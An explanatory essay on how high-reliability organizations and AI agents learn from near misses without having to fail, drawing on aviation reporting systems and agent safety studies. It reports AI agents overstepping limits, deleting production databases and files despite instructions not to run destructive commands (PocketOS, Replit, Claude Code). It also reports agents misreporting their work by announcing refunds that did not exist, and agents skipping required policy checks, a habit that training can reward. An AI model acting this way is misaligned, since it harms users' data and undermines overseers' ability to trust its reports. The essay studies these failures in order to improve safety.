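# How agents can learn high-stakes work without learning from their own failures

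## Why some organizations and agents cannot learn by failing

Trial-and-error learning means trying something, seeing how it turns out, and doing it differently next time if it went badly. Most human skills depend on it, and so does much of the training of artificial intelligence (AI). It stops working where a single serious failure does more harm than any lesson from it could justify. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews have worked under that condition for decades. A high-reliability organization is one that runs a hazardous system under pressure with very few serious failures. Much of what such organizations learn comes from near misses, simulator practice, analysis of what might have happened, and other organizations' accidents. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions on a computer and then carry them out, now do some work where a single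 failure could be this harmful.

In late April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database (the live copy that customers depend on) of PocketOS, which runs a management platform for rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. The agent deleted a storage volume with one request to Railway's programming interface, using an access token that PocketOS had created for routine work on web domains. PocketOS did not know that the token could also delete volumes, and the interface did not require confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been instructed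 not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, as Chandler reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026).

Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware, but PocketOS's customers still lost the 30 hours. Neither the agent nor its user could undo the command. They depended on Railway's staff, who at first seemed unable to recover anything.

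In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the harm could be repaired, 40% described harm that could not be fully repaired. Users lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about permanent losses than about files they quickly recovered.

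In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) examined 72 incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker in 62. In those 62, the agent did what it was asked to do but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. People normally stop making this sort of mistake after the first time.

### When a failure costs more than its lesson

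Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that organizations cannot rely on trial and error to improve some technical operations, because the harm from a major failure would outweigh the value of the lessons learned from it.

Suppose a failure causes a loss *L*, and its lesson improves each later attempt by an amount *g*. If *m* attempts remain, the lesson is worth *g* × *m*, so learning by failing is worthwhile only when *g* × *m* is greater than *L*. A baker who burns a loaf loses one loaf and bakes thousands of better ones. For an airline that loses an aircraft, *L* is enormous. If the failure closes the organization, *m* is zero and the lesson is worth nothing to it, though others may still learn from it. La Porte and Consolini described this as the fear that "the first error will be the last trial," according to a list of criteria by the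 political scientist Gene Rochlin that Roberts reproduces in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

La Porte, Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began this research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. While most disaster researchers started with organizations that had failed, the Berkeley group chose three that had many chances to fail but mostly had not: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the US Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

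A carrier of this class has about 6,000 people aboard and lands aircraft roughly a minute apart on a moving deck. Roberts counted twenty communication devices on the ships, from radios to sound-powered telephones, so that a safety-critical message could get through by more than one route. A second crew member watched what the first was doing. In emergencies, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. The air traffic system now handles around 45,000 flights a day, so an error rate of one in 10,000 flights, which would be very good in most human work, would mean four or five errors every day.

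These organizations cannot make themselves safe by doing less, either. Rochlin's criteria require high performance as well as high reliability, and the public notices almost immediately when either slips. Users of coding agents face a smaller version of this problem. Zhong and colleagues describe how an agent that asks permission before every step stalls its own work, and its users end up approving everything blindly or turning the questions off.

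Roberts acknowledges that most studies in this research choose organizations that look reliable and then look for what they have in common, which cannot show that those features cause the reliability. The researchers also knew little about the organizations' histories. In the 1930s, American air traffic centers tracked aircraft by pushing boat-shaped weights around on maps, and their staff had no direct radio link to pilots. The system took many years to reach the performance that the Berkeley group observed. Scholars still dispute how far such organizations avoid learning from their own errors.

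### What a clean record proves

Suppose an organization, or the developer of an AI agent, has never had a serious failure. How much does that show?

Less than one would hope. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

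$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small *p*, the left side is close to $e^{-np}$, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. So the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails.

Wang and colleagues attach a bound of this kind to their own null results. When a model caused no harm in 15 runs of a rebuilt incident, they still allow a harm rate of about 20%, and after 30 harmless runs, 11%. (They use a slightly more cautious formula.)

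A short record of success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, as a case from September 2026 shows. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports that a developer gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a series of eleven restoration tasks. The first ten went well. During the eleventh, the agent cleaned up a test folder containing 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. It followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored file contents that Git, the version-control system, would have needed to restore them. The story rests on one developer's Reddit post, since removed, but the statistical point doesn't depend on it, because ten tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

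If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so collecting the evidence in live operation carries the risk that the evidence is supposed to rule out. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble one another and the work to come. Strictly speaking, the count of trials therefore restarts from zero when a model is updated or given a new tool.

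In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 public records of agent-related events from across the industry, including 92 safety failures that no attacker had triggered, 87 of which did actual harm. They warn that nobody can calculate a failure rate from such a catalog, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong or estimate how many failures went undisclosed.

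### Substitutes for one's own failures

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), Weick drew a related conclusion about people. When a system runs reliably, its operators see the same uneventful result every day. They do not know how many mistakes they could have made, and nothing calls for their attention. Yet the result stays uneventful only because people constantly make small corrections. So an organization that avoids failure also loses its main source of information about how failure would happen.

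Weick thought that organizations that cannot learn by failing could learn from imagination, other people's experience, stories and simulations instead. He took stories especially seriously, and expected an organization that values its storytellers to be more reliable than one that dismisses them. A controller who has heard a colleague describe a bad night in detail has some idea of what can go wrong and what it looks like at the start, without having gone through it.

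In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) described two strategies for learning from rare events. An organization can experience an event more richly by attending to more of its details, collecting interpretations from people who saw it differently, and judging it by more standards than whether it ended well. A single flight or military operation contains hundreds of smaller decisions, each with consequences that someone can examine. An organization can also simulate experience by working through events that nearly happened or might have happened under other conditions. A sample can therefore be "fewer" than one, because the event under study need not have occurred.

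Both strategies carry the danger that a vivid story will give everyone the same wrong explanation. With only one event to go on, or none, there may be little evidence to correct it. March and colleagues discuss this danger in terms of reliability and validity. Learning is reliable, in their sense, when members of an organization come to share a stable interpretation of what happened, and valid when that interpretation helps them predict and control what happens next.

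Four practices grew out of this idea, or at least fit it. An organization can study near misses, events in which only chance or a last safeguard prevented harm. It can train its operators in simulators, where serious mistakes don't have serious consequences. It can use counterfactual analysis to work out what would have followed if some part of a real event had been different. It can also learn vicariously from the experience of others, especially their accidents. Peter Madsen gives a similar list in a chapter that Roberts summarizes, but he includes an organization's own direct experience. That seems right, since even a carrier crew makes small errors every day and can learn from them without serious harm.

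### How an AI agent learns by failing

Reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of trial and error. An agent observes its situation, picks an action, and then observes the new situation. Its *policy* is the rule or trained model that picks an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. The *reward* is a number that scores the run. Often this is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on how the run ended, such as whether a program passed its tests.

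Training then repeats a short cycle. The current policy produces a batch of trajectories, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions from high-scoring trajectories become more likely and actions from low-scoring ones less likely. The goal is a policy with the highest possible average reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a trajectory that it produces, and $R(\tau)$ the reward for that trajectory.

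The cycle depends on a *reset*, which returns the environment to its starting state so that the agent can try again. Suppose a developer trains an agent to fix a certain bug by making 64 identical copies of a small virtual computer and letting the agent try once in each. The agent fixes the bug in some copies, makes no progress in others, and wipes the database in one. Wiping the database earns a low reward, so the policy becomes slightly less likely to repeat the actions that led to it, and the developer discards all 64 copies. In this setting *L* is close to zero and *m* is as large as the computing budget allows, so failures do little harm and the agent can learn from many of them.

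Even so, the arrangement is weak against rare failures. If a policy causes a disaster in one run out of 10,000, a thousand training runs have about a 90% chance of containing no disaster. The outcome reward then carries no information about the disaster, so the policy can learn about it only by generalizing from something else.

After training, an agent can no longer reset and try again. *Acting once* means acting in a setting that cannot be reset, where the first serious error may end the task or cause permanent harm. An agent that acts once may still take thousands of steps and correct many mistakes along the way, such as a misspelled variable name. But it cannot start again from the same point after an irreversible error, a mistake whose harm no later action can undo. Researchers call a state with no way back a trap. Safe exploration, a branch of reinforcement learning, tries to let an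 agent learn by acting while keeping it from harmful actions.

Whether an action leads into a trap depends as much on the environment as on the action. Before Railway changed its policy, a delete request like the one Cursor sent took effect at once. Under a 48-hour delay, the same request leaves two days to notice the mistake. Zhong and colleagues applied this principle in a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. Such engineering can reduce the number of actions that an agent has to get right the first time, but not to zero, because a file system cannot undo harms such as leaking a password to a stranger.

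A single agent acting once also differs from many copies of a model each acting once. A developer may run thousands of copies on the same day. No copy can retry its own task, but the developer can use one copy's failure to improve the rest, by retraining the model on the trajectory that went wrong or by changing the instructions or permissions that every copy receives. Human organizations can do something similar with accident reports, but more slowly and with less certainty that everyone has read them.

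Lessons from failures are not shared automatically. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). It was one of the most widely discussed agent failures of that year. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the reported situation offline, using a software project whose tests ran against the production database, and gave it to current models more than a year after the incident. The models wiped the production data in about half of the runs. No data was lost in 15 control runs where the tests used a temporary database. Wang and colleagues could not see Replit's logs, so their version may differ from the original in details that mattered, but it contains the hazard that public reports had described.

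Copies also share blind spots. If one copy overlooks a hazard, the others are likely to overlook it too, and many may meet it before anyone has traced the first failure. This correlation also weakens the rule of three, because 30,000 runs by copies of one model on similar tasks amount to fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Sharing lessons helps only if the harm is limited to the copy that caused it, but a single agent can expose every customer's data by leaking the key that protects it. If 30,000 copies each independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making such an error, the chance that at least one makes it is 95%.

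## How organizations learn from near misses

Most errors that could cause an accident don't cause one, so even an organization that almost never has accidents can learn from its near misses. Near misses do far less harm than accidents, and the people involved are still alive to describe them.

"Near miss" is a loose term. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, quoted in a Georgetown University news story, covers any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected the safety of a flight, from a misheard radio call to two aircraft passing 100 feet apart. It is more useful to ask how many safeguards were left when the event ended.

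### Counting the barriers that failed

A barrier is a safeguard that must fail before an initiating error becomes an accident. Take an operation with 100 initiating errors a year and three barriers in a row. The first barrier misses 1 error in 10, the second 1 in 20 and the third 1 in 50. If they fail independently, the expected number of accidents per year is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.01$$

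or one a century. Without the last factor the answer is 0.5, so one event every two years gets past the first two barriers. An organization that studies those events has about 50 to learn from for every accident.

Now suppose the second barrier deteriorates, perhaps because a busy supervisor stops double-checking, and it misses 1 error in 5. Accidents become four times as frequent, at one every 25 years, but it will take a long time to see this in the accident record. The chance of getting through a year without an accident falls only from 99% to 96%, so an accident-free year is almost no evidence that the barrier is still sound. Events that get past two barriers, however, rise to two a year. Three of them in one year would be about 14 times as likely with the deteriorated barrier as with the sound one, so a year with that many near misses is strong evidence that something has changed.

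Near misses reveal much less about the last barrier. They show how often the organization depends on it, but not how well it works. In the original example, an organization would need about 20 years to see the third barrier tested ten times. Ten successes in a row could still come from a barrier that fails 26% of the time instead of 2%, which would mean an accident every eight years.

The arithmetic also assumes that the barriers fail independently, and real barriers often don't. One tired person may operate two of them, or darkness may weaken all three. Suppose that 1 error in 1,000 happens under conditions that disable every barrier at once. Those errors alone cause 0.1 accidents a year, and the total rises to one accident about every nine years. The number of near misses hardly changes, because errors made under those conditions become accidents instead, so counting near misses would give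 no warning. Someone has to read the individual reports to judge how close each event came to an accident and whether whatever defeated one barrier would also have defeated the next.

### The reporting system that followed TWA 514

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. United told its own pilots what had happened, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

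The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975. Pilots would be describing their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognized its enforcement role would discourage trust in the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA to serve as a neutral third party, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976 with FAA funding.

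Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53%, general aviation pilots 16% and flight attendants 15%. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent about 3% each.

Pilots who have broken a rule have a practical reason to report it. The FAA may still find that they committed a violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificates if they meet certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The pilot must also send the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. Because accidents don't qualify, the protection applies only to events that people can learn from without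 serious harm.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The ASRS staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. They group reports about the same event and select some for full analysis and entry into a public database. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter, sends back the top strip of the form as proof that they filed a report, and destroys the original.

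When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts an organization with the authority to fix it. It sends Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, and staff discuss some of both in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the edge of the runway, a change NASA could not have ordered. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts in fifty years, about one for every 280 reports.

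The system received around 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) puts the monthly average for 2025 at 11,000.

### Why report counts are not accident rates

The number of reports ASRS receives depends on how many flights there are, how often something goes wrong on them, and how often people report it. The total doesn't separate these factors, so a 25-fold rise since 1976 does not mean that flying has become 25 times as dangerous. Similarly, yearly reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the airline fleet, so the drop does not show that each flight became safer.

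Even the number of reports per flight would depend on both how much danger there was and how willing people were to report it. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a similar voluntary program for business aviation, saw reports of regulatory violations decline during 2025. According to AIN, it suggested several welcome explanations, including better compliance and preventive training, but cautioned that employees might have been reporting less. ACSF (2026) later reviewed its data and concluded that they were good for directing attention to where risk was concentrated, but not for measuring how much the risk had changed.

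The reports may also be inaccurate. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify them, and the people who write them may have misjudged a distance or missed much of what happened. For many purposes this matters little. If twenty crews describe the same confusing chart, the chart is worth checking, whatever fraction of all crews they represent.

### Near misses that feel like successes

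Near-miss reports are of little use if readers find them reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. If only luck separates a near miss from a failure, the manager's decisions were equally risky in both cases.

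In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses before asking them to make a decision. These participants chose a riskier option than people without the information did. Knowing about the near misses made them feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, and that feeling guided their choice. They therefore need not have concluded that the safeguard was stronger than it looked because it had just held.

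*Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (Kutsch, Siala and colleagues, 2025) summarizes work by Tinsley and others, which found that people were more likely to take corrective action when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened than when they saw it as one that did not happen. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so the way someone words the first summary of an event may influence what everyone else learns from it.

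People judging imaginary missions may behave differently from airlines with safety departments, so Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US commercial airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016). According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk.

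The danger in a near miss was "obvious" mostly when a similar event had already caused an accident. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reported that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, but looked less closely at aircraft that rolled on the runway when they should have been stationary. Madsen thought airlines were still better at learning from near misses than any other industry. He suggested that they look again at events the industry once considered unacceptable but that have since become common.

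This evidence is observational, and events that have never led to an accident may be less dangerous on average. If so, airlines are right to give them less attention. But an organization that takes a near miss seriously only after a similar one has killed somebody is still learning from accidents, and has gained little from the near misses.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described what happened in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

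The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river toward runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet, directly above the shoreline, would have had about 75 feet of vertical clearance from a jet on the normal glide path, and less if it strayed over the water. The route alone did not keep the aircraft safely apart. Controllers could tell a helicopter to wait, or they could approve "visual separation," in which the helicopter crew confirmed that they could see the airplane and took responsibility for avoiding it.

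Several barriers failed that night. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and had 12 aircraft 90 seconds before the collision, although enough staff were on duty to divide the work. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at one of the other airplanes approaching in the dark. Two radio messages that might have corrected him reached the cockpit with important words missing. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact, but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because its designers had disabled those instructions below 900 feet during descent, partly to prevent nuisance alarms.

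These barriers were far from independent. Darkness made it harder for both the crews and the controllers to tell which aircraft were on a collision course. Giving one controller both jobs also overloaded his assistant, who was writing down helicopter details when the tower's conflict alarm went off. The 900-foot limit removed the last automatic barrier from every encounter at that crossing, including the earlier ones.

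The limit also removed evidence of conflicts, because collision-avoidance systems could not issue instructions to climb or descend at the height where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. In the five years before the accident, systems near Reagan issued 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport therefore looked safer than average on a measure that excluded conflicts at that height. PSA required its pilots to report these instructions, but not conflicts at heights where the system gave none.

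Other records did contain close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Period | Encounters | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically | Oct. 2021–Dec. 2024 | 15,214 | FAA |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically | Oct. 2021–Dec. 2024 | 85 | FAA |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | Feb. 2020–Oct. 2024 | 85 | Airlines and a shared data program |
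| Voluntary reports by controllers | Jan. 2011–Aug. 2023 | 26 | FAA |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | Mar. 2013–Mar. 2024 | 90 | FAA |
| ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct. 2019–Feb. 2025 | 0 | Army |

Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year through their employers' programs, while the public ASRS database gained fewer than one a year about the same airspace. An estimate of the danger based on a single source would have depended mostly on the choice of source.

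The radar figures need some care too. They do not show whether the pilots could see each other, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been visual separation working as intended. The 85 closest are harder to explain away. They amount to about one in every 11,000 of the airport's 944,179 commercial operations in that period. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, which is less than half of what its own counts imply.)

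By the rule of three, more than 15,000 encounters without a collision are compatible with one collision in every 5,000 encounters, or almost one a year at 390 encounters a month. Yet such a record could easily look like proof that the arrangement worked. In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) said that visual separation had worked so many times that controllers expected it to work again. This made it harder for them to notice when a pilot was not keeping clear, especially under a heavy workload. Dillon and Tinsley's participants became more comfortable with risk after reading about a near miss, and the controllers had years of such experience.

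### What has to happen after someone files a report

A reporting system needs to protect the people who use it. This protection seems to have worked reasonably well at Reagan's tower, where controllers filed 520 voluntary reports on all subjects in under 13 years and told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organization, some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to the NTSB until her retirement was final.

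Protecting people from punishment doesn't guarantee that they will file reports, however. Army pilots also said they could raise concerns without being punished, yet the helicopter's brigade had received no hazard reports from its pilots in the year before the collision. The pilots did not explain why. The NTSB pointed to research in which pilots cited the effort of filing a report, fear of the consequences, and doubt that anything would change. That doubt may have been reasonable in this case, because the battalion's safety officer, who was also a pilot, could devote only about a quarter of his safety work to aviation. The rest went to ground safety and occupational health.

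Some helicopter crews had nothing to report because they didn't know anything had happened. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an alarm in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot may never find out, and the FAA had no established process for telling the crew. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned, after the accident, that its aircraft had been setting off such alarms. This is only one case, but it is encouraging that the information alone was enough to prompt a change.

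Somebody also has to analyze the records for risk. FAA software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 as potentially dangerous. Reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not classify any of the encounters as a near midair collision. The FAA also had flight tracks showing that 260 of 523 helicopters on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude ceiling at some point during a 13-month period, but nobody had used the tracks to check altitudes before the collision. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close," so it could not easily compare encounters across airports or years. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA write a definition and publish a database of the encounters that meet it.

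The tower's controllers came closest to the right analysis. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, the controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled proposing this again in later years. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security, but the NTSB found no documents of the proposals or any answer. In 2022 the group used the FAA's encounter data to identify three "hotspots", including the place where the aircraft later collided, and asked the FAA to add a warning about each to the helicopter chart. The FAA declined because its specification for such charts did not include hotspots, a term it reserved for places on the ground.

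The controllers could identify the hazard but had no authority to move the route. That decision belonged to senior FAA managers, who were supposed to review the helicopter charts every year, but the FAA could not produce records of those reviews. Requiring a named manager to answer each proposal in writing might not have changed the decision, since the security objection may have been serious. But that manager would have had to weigh the objection against the risk of a collision, and the next reviewer could have checked the reasoning. The FAA removed Route 4 from its charts after the accident.

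## Near misses in the records of AI agents

AI agents leave a fuller record of near misses than pilots do. A pilot's near-miss report exists only if somebody noticed the event, thought it worth mentioning and found time to write it down. The software around an agent normally logs every instruction the agent receives, every command it issues and every result that comes back, whether or not anything goes wrong. An analyst who thinks of a new kind of near miss can therefore search old logs for it. She can also count the runs in which it didn't happen and calculate a rate, which nobody can do with ASRS reports.

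Analysts need the logs because an agent's own account of its work is unreliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents told simulated customers with the database records. In nearly half of the failed runs on airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by announcing a success, such as a refund that did not exist. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting these false claims, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A much simpler program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83.

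### How training can strengthen a lucky habit

Training with an outcome reward uses little of this record, because a whole run may score only 1 or 0, as in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025).

Suppose an airline refunds customers who cancel within 24 hours of booking, and a customer writes that she booked this morning. The agent can look up the booking time or believe her. Suppose 99 customers in 100 tell the truth, and the reward is 1 when the database ends in the right state. An agent that never checks earns an average reward of 0.99. An agent that always checks catches every false claim, but the extra step gives it another chance to misread a record or run out of time, and it fails in 2 runs out of 100. Its average reward is 0.98, so training makes checking less likely.

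If an unjustified refund costs the airline $500 and a botched lookup costs $5 in staff time to fix, the agent that never checks costs the airline $5,000 over 1,000 conversations. That is 50 times the careful agent's $100, even though the agent that never checks earns the higher reward.

Even if lookups never failed, a batch of 32 training runs that skip the check would have a 72% chance of containing no lying customer, in which case its scores would show no sign of the problem. Real customers may also become less honest than those in training, since anyone who discovers that the agent doesn't check has a reason to lie to it.

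Hidden violations seem to be common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes and found procedural violations in 27–78% of them. Their definition of a violation is broad, and Advani points out that they relied partly on language-model judges, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

The obvious remedy is to grade the whole run. *RUBAS* (2026) describes training agents with separate scores for their choice of tools, the inputs they pass to those tools, the safety of their replies, and their helpfulness. This training made agents safer on several benchmarks without making them less useful. But someone has to specify what a careful run looks like before a program can grade one.

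### From a written policy to a near-miss detector

Many companies already have a policy manual that serves as such a specification. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) used one to find runs that ended correctly by luck. It builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system from the same group at IBM. In ToolGuard, a language model reads the manual, matches each rule to the tool it restricts, and writes a short program, called a guard, to test the rule. For the 24-hour rule, the guard fetches the reservation and compares the booking time with the current time. In live use, the guard runs before the agent acts and blocks any action that would break the rule.

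Rabinovich and colleagues ran the guards on finished runs instead. For each action that changed data, they replayed the guard and noted which facts it had to look up. Then they searched the earlier part of the log for any lookup by the agent that would have supplied those facts. Several lookups may do, since an agent can learn a booking time from the reservation itself or from a list of the customer's reservations. If $F$ is the set of facts that the guard needs for an action $a$, and $R_f$ the set of lookups that can supply fact $f$, then

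$$\text{unchecked}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if, for some } f \in F,\ \text{no lookup in } R_f \text{ came before } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A run counts as a near miss if the agent took an unchecked action but the database still ended in the right state. In aviation terms, the agent skipped a barrier, but the initiating error, a false claim by the customer, happened not to occur.

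They gave six models 50 airline tasks, four times each:

| Model | Runs that broke a policy | Near misses among runs that changed data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 12.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 20.7% | 8.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.5% | 14.4% |

GPT-5-chat broke a policy least often but had the most near misses, so a developer who compared only violations would have picked the model that most often avoided a violation by luck. I would not put much weight on the ranking, because each model had only 8 to 17 near misses and chance could explain much of the difference. In the most common near miss, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without checking that the flight was available.

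The detector needs checking too. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all those labels, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17–20% of the same runs, mostly because it failed to detect lookups that were in the log.

A subtler weakness is that the metric records only whether a lookup happened, not what the agent did with the answer. That is fine for an audit, but if a developer put the metric into the training reward, an agent could fetch the booking time, ignore it, and still earn full marks.

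Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, later measured near misses per action. In successful runs by a newer model, GPT-5.4, 25.4% of data-changing actions in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked at least one required lookup. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a single run can contain several actions and the denominator excludes failed runs.

The paper's own system, PolicyGuide, turns the manual into a flowchart. A second model tracks where each request stands in the flowchart and tells the agent what to do next. PolicyGuide lowered the shares to 15.6% and 34.7%. An earlier guard only checked each data-changing action as the agent proposed it. That guard stopped more forbidden changes in the airline tasks but left the shares at 32.5% and 47.3%, so blocking bad actions evidently doesn't always make an agent more careful.

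On telecom tasks, the metric was zero for every system. Kang and colleagues treat this result as uninformative because the guards could not express the order of steps that telecom repairs require. Two of the researchers wrote out the required order by hand and found that the unguided agent had followed it in 28 of its 79 successful runs, compared with 90 of 142 with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide makes conversations take more than five times as long and adds roughly 40 cents to the cost of each.

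### Where long runs first go wrong

A policy manual helps only with hazards that somebody foresaw. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents go wrong more generally, using 2,518 runs by many models. The agents worked through a command line in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565, and analyzed biological data in 102.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Merely reading a file didn't count, but a wrong step could count even if a later one made up for it. The annotators agreed fairly well, with scores of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was (0 is chance agreement and 1 is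 perfect). A third person settled disagreements.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, with rates of 72% in software repair and 19% in command-line work. The software agents recovered because failing tests and error messages exposed mistakes they had missed, not because they were more alert. In 76% of cases, they did not notice the mistake through their own reasoning. Command-line agents usually noticed a problem but had less feedback to guide a repair. In biology, agents tended to miss their mistakes and fail to fix them. Rahman and colleagues call these contrasts directional because they rest on smaller samples than the main findings.

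Mistakes were also more likely after other mistakes. In software repair, 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps that followed a wrong one. Yet in 84% of failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked fine by itself, so someone who read only the end of the log would usually have found nothing wrong.

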